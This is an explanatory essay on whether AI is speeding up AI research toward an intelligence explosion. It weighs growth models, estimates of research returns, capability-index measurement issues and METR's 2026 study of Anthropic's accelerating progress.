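A more serious problem is that the datasets are not really independent. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces where the figures come from. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. The economist Bradford DeLong built his world output series partly from Kremer's population figures. Johansen and Sornette used DeLong's series, so it is hardly surprising that they got similar dates from population and output. On Equitable Growth's website, DeLong himself warns that agreement with other estimates doesn't make a set of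 figures correct.

Even if we accept the numbers, the acceleration was uneven. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.12% a year between 1000 BC and AD 1, but by only 0.04% a year over the next thousand years, even though it had more than tripled by the start of that second period. In the model, a larger population should grow faster. The general rise is much clearer over longer periods. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04% from then until AD 1, and about 0.07% between AD 1 and 1600.

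In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that such data cannot support a smooth hyperbola stretching back thousands of years. He thought that a few separate jumps, mainly the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution, explained the record about as well. Kremer's own tests were inconclusive. He found no clear break at 1800 in his full data, but found one when he left out the years after 1960.

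The economist Robin Hanson had worked out a version of the jump theory in 2000. He described history as a sequence of eras, each with its own roughly constant growth rate. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. If a new era brought another jump of similar size, the economy would double in weeks or months.

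The choice between the two theories matters more than the exact date of any pole. If growth follows a smooth hyperbola, anyone with good data can see the pole coming centuries ahead. If it moves in jumps, farmers in 1700 could not have predicted the steam engine from past growth, and we cannot use past growth to date the next jump. Hanson's theory supports the event view in one way, since under it growth has changed abruptly before and could do so again. But it includes only two earlier jumps, which is very little to base a forecast on.

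### Could AI close the loop again?

Von Foerster's date failed because better technology stopped leading to more people. That doesn't refute Kremer's mechanism, because the other link in it, from more people to more ideas, may be as strong as ever.

AI might restore the broken link between economic output and the number of researchers. A country that wants more human researchers has to wait for children to grow up, and rich countries are having fewer children. If AI systems can do research, a company can add researchers by buying computers. Better technology would then raise output, and the extra output would pay for more AI researchers to improve technology further.

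We can't tell from population history whether this new loop would accelerate. Kremer also considered a more general rule for ideas, based on work by the economist Charles Jones: dA/dt = g × p^m × A^n. The power m shows how much extra researchers add. It is above 1 if they help one another and below 1 if they mostly duplicate each other's work. Similarly, n shows how existing technology affects new discoveries, and it is low if discoveries get harder as technology advances.

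In the old loop, population was proportional to A³, so dA/dt was proportional to A^(3m + n). This matches the hyperbola in the population data only if 3m + n = 4. Suppose instead that AI does the research, the number of AI researchers is proportional to world output, and output is proportional to A. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(m + n), and there is a pole only if m + n > 1.

| | m = 1.2, n = 0.4 | m = 1.67, n = −1 |
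|---|---|---|
| Human loop (3m + n) | 4 | 4 |
| AI loop (m + n) | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| Growth with AI researchers | hyperbolic, with a pole | slower than exponential |

Both columns give the same population history but opposite futures. The human loop was powerful because a doubling of technology eventually produced eight times as many people. In this version of the AI loop, a doubling produces only twice as many researchers, so how quickly discoveries get harder matters much more.

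Kremer reached the values in the first column by assuming that technology grows by 2% a year in modern economies while population grows by 1%. This treats research effort as growing no faster than population. The number of researchers has grown much faster, which points to a lower value of n and a weaker loop. But computers have become cheaper very quickly, so each doubling of output might pay for far more than twice as many AI researchers.

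The old loop broke because parents who could afford more children decided to have fewer. The new one could also break if the owners of AI systems spend their gains on something other than research. But a company competing with others has stronger reasons to keep reinvesting than a family has to have more children.

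## Does AI speed up AI research faster than the research gets harder?

In the simple feedback model, AI progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if the returns to research, r, are above 1. By late 2026, AI companies had released enough data for people to debate whether r is above 1 in practice.

### Three links in the loop

In early November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that Anthropic's AI models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A week later, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reconsidered three links in the feedback loop: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Total effort also includes the computing power researchers need to test their ideas.

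*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu et al., 2026) shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities of these links around the loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose 1% better software supplies a% more labour, 1% more labour adds b% to research effort, and 1% more cumulative effort makes the software r% better. Progress then accelerates if a × b × r is above 1.

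The simple feedback model sets a and b to 1, so only r matters. If experiments need computing power as much as they need labour, b is 0.5 and r must exceed 2. But if better models are cleverer as well as cheaper to run, a might be 2, and r again only has to exceed 1. Wu and co-authors roughly estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but the loops seem to be getting stronger.

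Davidson revised this link the most because a moderate improvement in models had brought a large increase in labour. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research, and GovAI expects full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

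We can't infer how much more research gets done from the share of work that AI completes. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the increase in July 2026 from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest model implies that each researcher gets as much done as if she were working 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as fast. The true figure would be lower if AI writes wordier code or code that isn't much needed, and Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

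The median respondent to a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff reported a higher figure, a fourfold increase in output. Self-reports can be unreliable, though. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

Some economists expected extra labour to achieve little unless computing power also grew faster. Davidson thinks the doubled pace at Anthropic rules out this strong version of the bottleneck argument, because labour accelerated and the growth of computing power did not. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could plausibly hold back research later.

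How much this matters depends on b. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that research speed is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With computing power fixed, that makes b 0.55, so r has to exceed about 1.8 instead of 1. The threshold would come back down if, as Eth and Davidson argued earlier, better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, the supply of experiments keeps pace with the supply of AI researchers.

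That reply is less convincing for algorithms that work well only in large models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study in which researchers retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which changes that depend on scale contributed 2,700-fold, leaving about 2.6-fold for everything else. If most discoveries depend on scale, a company that stopped building larger models might make few new discoveries, however many AI researchers it had. Davidson mentions the same possibility but notes that METR saw no bottleneck coming at Anthropic.

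Davidson became slightly more optimistic about how much additional research effort improves models, because some recent progress came from unusually productive methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. He also points out that if AI supplied little extra labour, research effort must have become more productive to explain the faster progress.

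*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, which is the usual evidence on the other side. But over about 43 years, chip density doubled more than 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r, the ratio of these doublings, was roughly 5. Ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. Moore's Law produced no explosion despite this high r because the chips weren't doing the research.

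Economists also disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Fort and co-authors, which used more than four decades of data on American companies and found that they were, if anything, getting more ideas per dollar of research. But patents and company growth are very different from the efficiency of AI software, so neither study gives us much evidence about r for AI.

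Direct estimates are more useful. Tadepalli collects several, which mostly compare how fast software improved with how fast research inputs grew.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (separate estimate) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Cost of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
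| Several fields (Eth and Davidson) | none | 1–4 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the language model estimate exceeds the 1.8 that Greenblatt's weights would require. Most of the ranges are too wide to settle the question even without a shortage of computing power.

### Two conditions that must both hold

In Davidson's description of the loop, a strong link can make up for a weak one. Tadepalli of GovAI argues that two kinds of improvement cannot make up for each other in this way.

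Tadepalli objects to the standard economic model because it treats research labour as a single quantity. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and he also finds it implausible that many copies of a weaker AI could replace a very capable one.

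He instead divides AI research into a large number of tasks, all of which humans can do. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. The numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed, so an explosion in this model has to come from software alone.

The tasks also depend on one another. A parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra output on some tasks makes up for low output on others. At σ = 0, the extra output doesn't help, so the slowest task limits total output. If L is the output of the human researchers working alone and α is the share of tasks AI can do, total research output can never exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), even with unlimited computing power. The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of L.

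| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 |

If efficiency keeps improving but AI never can do more than 90% of research tasks, research output levels off. New ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the parts of a process that don't improve come to account for most of its cost.

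Suppose AI learns to do more tasks but never becomes more efficient. If there are 1,000 human researchers and the chips can do the work of 5,000 more, total output can never exceed that of 6,000 researchers. Learning new tasks only spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI workers.

The technology level A grows according to dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β), where R is research output and δ is a constant. The power λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A 1% rise in A makes AI η% more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. An explosion requires both of these:

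- efficiency returns, λη/β, above 1
- capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β), above 1

In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up. The efficiency returns are the same quantity as r, except that Tadepalli measures the computing power needed to run models, while most earlier estimates measured the power needed to train them. The power needed to run models determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

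### How Tadepalli gets 49%

Nobody can observe A directly, but if research and technology both grew steadily in the past, each return is a ratio of measurable growth rates. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates and finds that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required doubling.

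Estimating the capability returns takes more steps, since no one has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

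Together, these figures imply that software progress alone shrinks the human-only share of tasks about 3.2-fold a year. With σ at 0.61, a value from an earlier model of AI and the economy, that share only has to shrink about 1.4-fold a year. The capability returns are the ratio of the first rate to the second, which is 3.45 when both are expressed as continuous rates.

Both conditions hold on these central estimates, but the inputs are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, AI learned new tasks fast enough but efficiency grew too slowly. In 7%, only the efficiency condition held, and in the remaining 7%, neither condition held. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of simulations.

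The 49% is the share of random draws that produce an explosion, so it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because it only requires comparing the two returns. But it still assumes that METR's test tasks have roughly the same spread of lengths as real AI research. Projects that take months are rare in any set of tests, and AI may take them over last.

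The model leaves out computing power for experiments. Kwa says the supply of computing power is tripling every year. If we count it as 45% of research input, as Greenblatt does, total input has been growing at about 0.97 a year instead of 0.86, and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.95. That small correction would change the central estimate from an explosion to a slowdown.

Two other omissions work in the opposite direction, toward underestimating how much AI speeds up research. The model treats an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue as only more efficient. It also assumes that some tasks will always need humans, so it never reaches full automation, although some experts expect nearly complete automation within a few years.

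The model has a pole when both conditions hold, but a pole is unlikely in practice because of Ord's point about rounds of improvement. If each round took a month and doubled the software's efficiency, there would be no pole, but the software would still become 4,096 times as efficient in a year.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

METR's report gives a way to infer how much labour AI must be supplying from the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that capabilities at Anthropic are improving twice as fast as before and that AI is the main reason. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

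The calculation first separates software from hardware. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, faster algorithmic progress has to account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms used to contribute half of all progress, their contribution must triple to double the overall pace of progress, rising from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old overall pace. If they used to contribute two-thirds, it must grow 2.5-fold. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, but she widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

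She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour. To discover better algorithms two to three times as fast, a company needs four to nine times as much labour. This estimate depends heavily on the weight given to labour (b in the loop).

| Weight of labour | Labour needed to double the rate of discovery | Labour needed to triple it |
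|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| 0.3 | 10× | 39× |

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the company needs still more labour to keep up the new pace, but hiring hasn't sped up. Suppose labour had to grow 2.4-fold a year to sustain the old pace. Sustaining twice that pace takes growth of 2.4², or about 5.8-fold, a year. If hiring still provides 2.4-fold, AI has to provide the other 2.4-fold. After six months, the uplift from AI must be about 1.5 times what it was at the start, so the required uplift rises from 4–9 to roughly 6–14. Cotra's own rough figure is ten.

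She stresses that this is more like giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes in the outside world than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done. Staff at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, which fits her tenfold comparison well.

Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 is much lower than Cotra's, but he counted only help with coding and used data from the spring. By his method, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require a hundredfold increase in code. Either AI now helps a great deal with the rest of the job, or Cotra's figure is too high. Her calculation also can't test whether labour drives progress, because it assumes that it does and uses that assumption to work out how much labour there must have been.

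Both sides can cite this result. If AI has made researchers ten times as productive, better models greatly increase effective research labour. But a tenfold increase that only doubles the pace of progress is also an example of the diminishing returns sceptics describe.

### The sceptics' case

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but he argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. If a loop with a product of 1 is self-sustaining, his estimate implies a current product of about 0.1 to 0.2. A loop that weak would still add to progress, but the extra gains would soon fade.

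Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that each further improvement in AI speeds up research by less. He also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He saw no sign that progress was accelerating when he wrote in September 2026.

METR's report has since undermined that last point, and some other sceptics now accept that progress has sped up. The argument that AI merely keeps pace is stronger. If AI's help only replaces what companies lose as ideas get harder to find, people could see AI doing more and more of the research without progress getting faster. Naam says he could be wrong, as forecasters have often underestimated AI, and asks for better data.

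He also relies on figures from OpenAI. According to Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. GovAI cites OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Both can be true, because a task of several days is short compared with a year-long project. In a follow-up post, Naam argued that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. If so, a million copies of an AI would supply far less labour than a million researchers.

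In *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at spending and, according to Smith, found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

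Rising research costs alone can't settle whether there will be an explosion, because the feedback model already includes them. In the model, the research cost of doubling software efficiency rises by 59% with each doubling when r is 1.5, which still produces an explosion, and by 169% when r is 0.7, which doesn't. Spending data would be evidence against an explosion if they showed this cost more than doubling each time, and if they separated research from the cost of training and running ever larger models.

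The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are among those who emphasise "weak links", the tasks that stay slow after everything around them has sped up. Their 2026 paper is subtitled *How weak links tame the growth explosion*. Tadepalli says his own model works in almost the same way as theirs and similar ones, with σ measuring how weak the links are.

With his figures, setting σ to 0, the most pessimistic value, lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.35, which is still enough for an explosion. They fall below 1 if, in addition, each doubling of the time horizon automates only 30% of the remaining human work instead of 60%. So in this model, weak links alone don't prevent an explosion, but they do if AI is also slow to take over the remaining tasks.

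Kwa's work on code also suggests that σ is above 0. If coding were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers who spent half their time on each could at most double their code output, however much AI sped up their coding, but they produced eight times as much. Kwa concludes that σ between coding and the rest of the job is probably at least 0.5, assuming the extra code was worth writing.

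If some research tasks always needed humans, research could not accelerate forever. But if humans were needed for only 1% of tasks, the ceiling on research output would be between 100 and 130,000 times what humans could do alone, depending on σ. An increase that large would still feel dramatic, even if ideas became much harder to find.

Another reason to doubt an explosion is that it requires a chain of developments. Companies have to delegate research tasks to AI, AI then has to take over entire research jobs, this has to speed up research as a whole, and research has to keep accelerating. The gains also have to spread beyond AI research. Wu and co-authors treat this as a separate question, because AI could get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving much at other valuable work.

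Delegation, the first step, is already happening. If each of the four later steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be about 24%, and at 90% each it would be about 66%. People who find every step plausible can therefore still doubt the conclusion. But even if a late step failed, the earlier ones would still have large effects. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerated further, and he doesn't think society could handle that. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects rapid progress for a year or more but no fast takeoff.

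### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks these sceptics underestimate how suddenly AI can master a field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he recalls that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

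Patel accepts Ord's criticism that AI has so far shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. He replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, through great persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. He thinks AI research rewards these qualities even more than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method improves its models. Trying thousands of minor changes to a training method could be very valuable, even though working through thousands of minor conjectures would do little for mathematics.

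His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central component. If so, the transformer was delayed by a shortage of people to connect the ideas.

The example looks easier in hindsight than it would have been in 2015, when researchers had many promising combinations of ideas to choose from and testing them all would have taken a lot of computing power. A computer can check a finished proof with little computing power, but finding out whether a change helps a very large model may require training one. The comparison with mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI could soon supply much more research labour, but weaker evidence that this labour would speed up progress.

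Patel also concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that it is wrong to assume a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. He says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Mathematics may suit such systems unusually well, because a problem comes with most of what the solver needs to know, while a research job involves months of learning what works in a particular laboratory.

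### The values in dispute

Both sides agree that ideas get harder to find and that AI is supplying more labour, but they disagree about the values of a few numbers.

| Quantity | Value that favours an explosion | Value that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.89 (language models) | 0.83 (computer chess) |
| Weight of labour in research effort, b | near 1, if better software also makes experiments cheaper | about 0.5 |
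| Yearly gain in software efficiency | 3.2-fold (falling prices for running models) | 9% (only gains that don't depend on scale) |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.83 | 0 |
| Remaining human work automated by each doubling of the time horizon | 73% | 30% |
| Strength of the whole loop, where 1 is self-sustaining | 1.07 (Tadepalli's central estimate) | 0.1 to 0.2 (Naam) |

In Tadepalli's simulations, whether an explosion occurs depends most on the yearly gain in efficiency. Knowing that gain exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing σ would remove only 2%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His central estimate is a 2.5-fold gain each year, and the explosion disappears if the true figure is below about 2.36.

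## Is the measured acceleration in AI real or a product of the yardstick?

Cotra's calculation began from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate depends on a capability index, which gives each AI model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). If the index's scale is uneven, that could account for some or all of the measured speed-up.

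### How a capability index works

Researchers need an index because no single benchmark stays useful for long. Within months or a few years, the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. Older models also score zero on the tests that are hard enough for new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) therefore puts 38 benchmarks on a common scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

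The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once, without using the models' release dates.

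Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on it, which puts B 10 points above A. B scores only 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above B's capability. If model C scores 50% on the harder benchmark, it is 20 points above A, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

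The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. This choice doesn't affect measurements of acceleration. Doubling every score would double the slope of the trend both before and after a break, so their ratio would stay the same.

A bigger problem is whether a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This equality comes from the formula, in which ten more points multiply a model's ratio of marks gained to marks lost by e^(10α) wherever the model starts, where α is the benchmark's slope. The factor is 2.2 on WeirdML (α = 0.08) and 8.2 on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21).

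But the formula is an assumption. Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because it is simple and roughly matches how benchmark scores behave. Another curve might fit about as well and space the models differently. Nobody can check the spacing by observing capability directly. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that for an unobserved quantity like this, "the choice of a scale is arbitrary".

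### One series on three scales

Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each scores 10 points more on Epoch's index than the last. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The table assumes that this relationship always holds and that the first model has a horizon of one minute. The last column gives the models' expected scores on a benchmark with a difficulty of 125 and a slope of 0.1.

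| Year | Index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 minute | 8% |
| 1 | 110 | 4 minutes | 18% |
| 2 | 120 | 16 minutes | 38% |
| 3 | 130 | 64 minutes | 62% |
| 4 | 140 | 4.3 hours | 82% |
| 5 | 150 | 17 hours | 92% |

All three columns describe the same models and rank them in the same order, but the index rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows faster and faster, and the benchmark score accelerates and then levels off. Depending on the column, the same models can therefore be used to support an expectation of steady progress, an explosion or a plateau.

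An uneven scale can also create a sudden break. If every point above 120 counted double, the index would read 100, 110, 120, 140, 160 and 180. The pace would seem to double after year 2, although the real pace had not changed. Similarly, METR's speed-up would disappear if each point above the level that Anthropic had reached by October 2025 represented about half as much real progress as a point below it.

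*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using Epoch's index to measure the pace of AI progress, because the index can track how fast capabilities change even if it misses some aspects of real-world performance. This is partly right, since a general acceleration would probably show up in whichever skills the benchmarks cover. But a rate of progress depends much more on the scale than a ranking does, because stretching the scale can change the rate without changing which model is best.

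Equal multiples of a time horizon are not equally hard for AI to achieve, although measuring in minutes of human work makes this yardstick seem safer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, while beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

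Models that improved steadily would appear to improve suddenly as they passed through that range. This may have exaggerated some of the progress after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. This effect can't explain a speed-up among the best models of late 2026, which are far beyond the range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### The "mirage" of sudden abilities

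AI researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier. In 2022, some reported "emergent abilities", such as multi-step reasoning, that were absent in small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps were artifacts of the choice of metric.

Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

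| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

If a model improves by the same amount at every step but gets credit only for fully correct answers, its score will stay near zero for a long time and then jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing metrics with smoother ones, the sharp jumps became gradual, predictable curves.

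Later researchers found that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tracked models through training and recorded both whether they chose the correct answer and the probability they gave it. On both measures, performance began to improve only after the model's general error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. Even on a continuous measure, their results fell into separate clusters, which a chart of the average would hide.

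The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises the criterion that Schaeffer and colleagues used. Under that criterion, if four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the last step would not count as emergence, although most people would call it a jump. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that some jumps could be real.

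A metric can therefore create some jumps but not all of them, so it helps to check whether a surprising change appears on several different measures.

### A doubling in 2024

Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics questions, and one built from WeirdML. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted the results of later models, mainly over the following six months.

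Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to ordinary language models and to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A hyperbola with a pole was one of the eight candidate fits but wasn't the best overall, although several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well on individual measures.

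WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training for such conditions. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can easily train models by rewarding correct answers. Their agreement is good evidence of acceleration in those fields but weaker evidence of acceleration in AI generally.

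Ho and colleagues dated the break to April 2024, when the slope of their index rose by a factor of 1.95. Their detection method can find a real doubling within two or three months, but in simulated data without any acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. The later agreement between Epoch's measures makes a false alarm less likely here.

AI systems in 2024 were not good enough at research to have caused a doubling of pace. The likely cause was a new training method that people had developed. An index can therefore show a doubling even when AI is not speeding up AI research, so METR also needed evidence about what caused the doubling at Anthropic.

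### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave the team free use of its models. The team's access was unusually deep but had limits.

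METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace had about doubled, but its staff would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

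The figures range from 1.1, a change hardly anyone would notice, to 2.9, which would mean Anthropic was making almost three years of progress in one. But they are all above 1, so the direction of the change is less uncertain than its size.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller when their models are included. Outsiders can't easily decide between the two. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

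A single exceptional model can also cause a one-time jump that looks like a faster trend. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 8. The index rises by 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual amount, then goes back to rising by 15 the next year.

Anthropic's Mythos, a larger type of model introduced in 2026, might have been such a step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a step, but argues that the unreleased models METR included rule it out. Adding those models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to allow for both a step and a change of slope. In the redrawn chart, the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier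 one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later. So part of the apparent doubling may be a step, but most of it remains.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 72 percentage points of the 90% increase. Without AI's help, progress would still be about 18% faster than before.

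According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Hiring may be one of them. As dprkay points out, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor.

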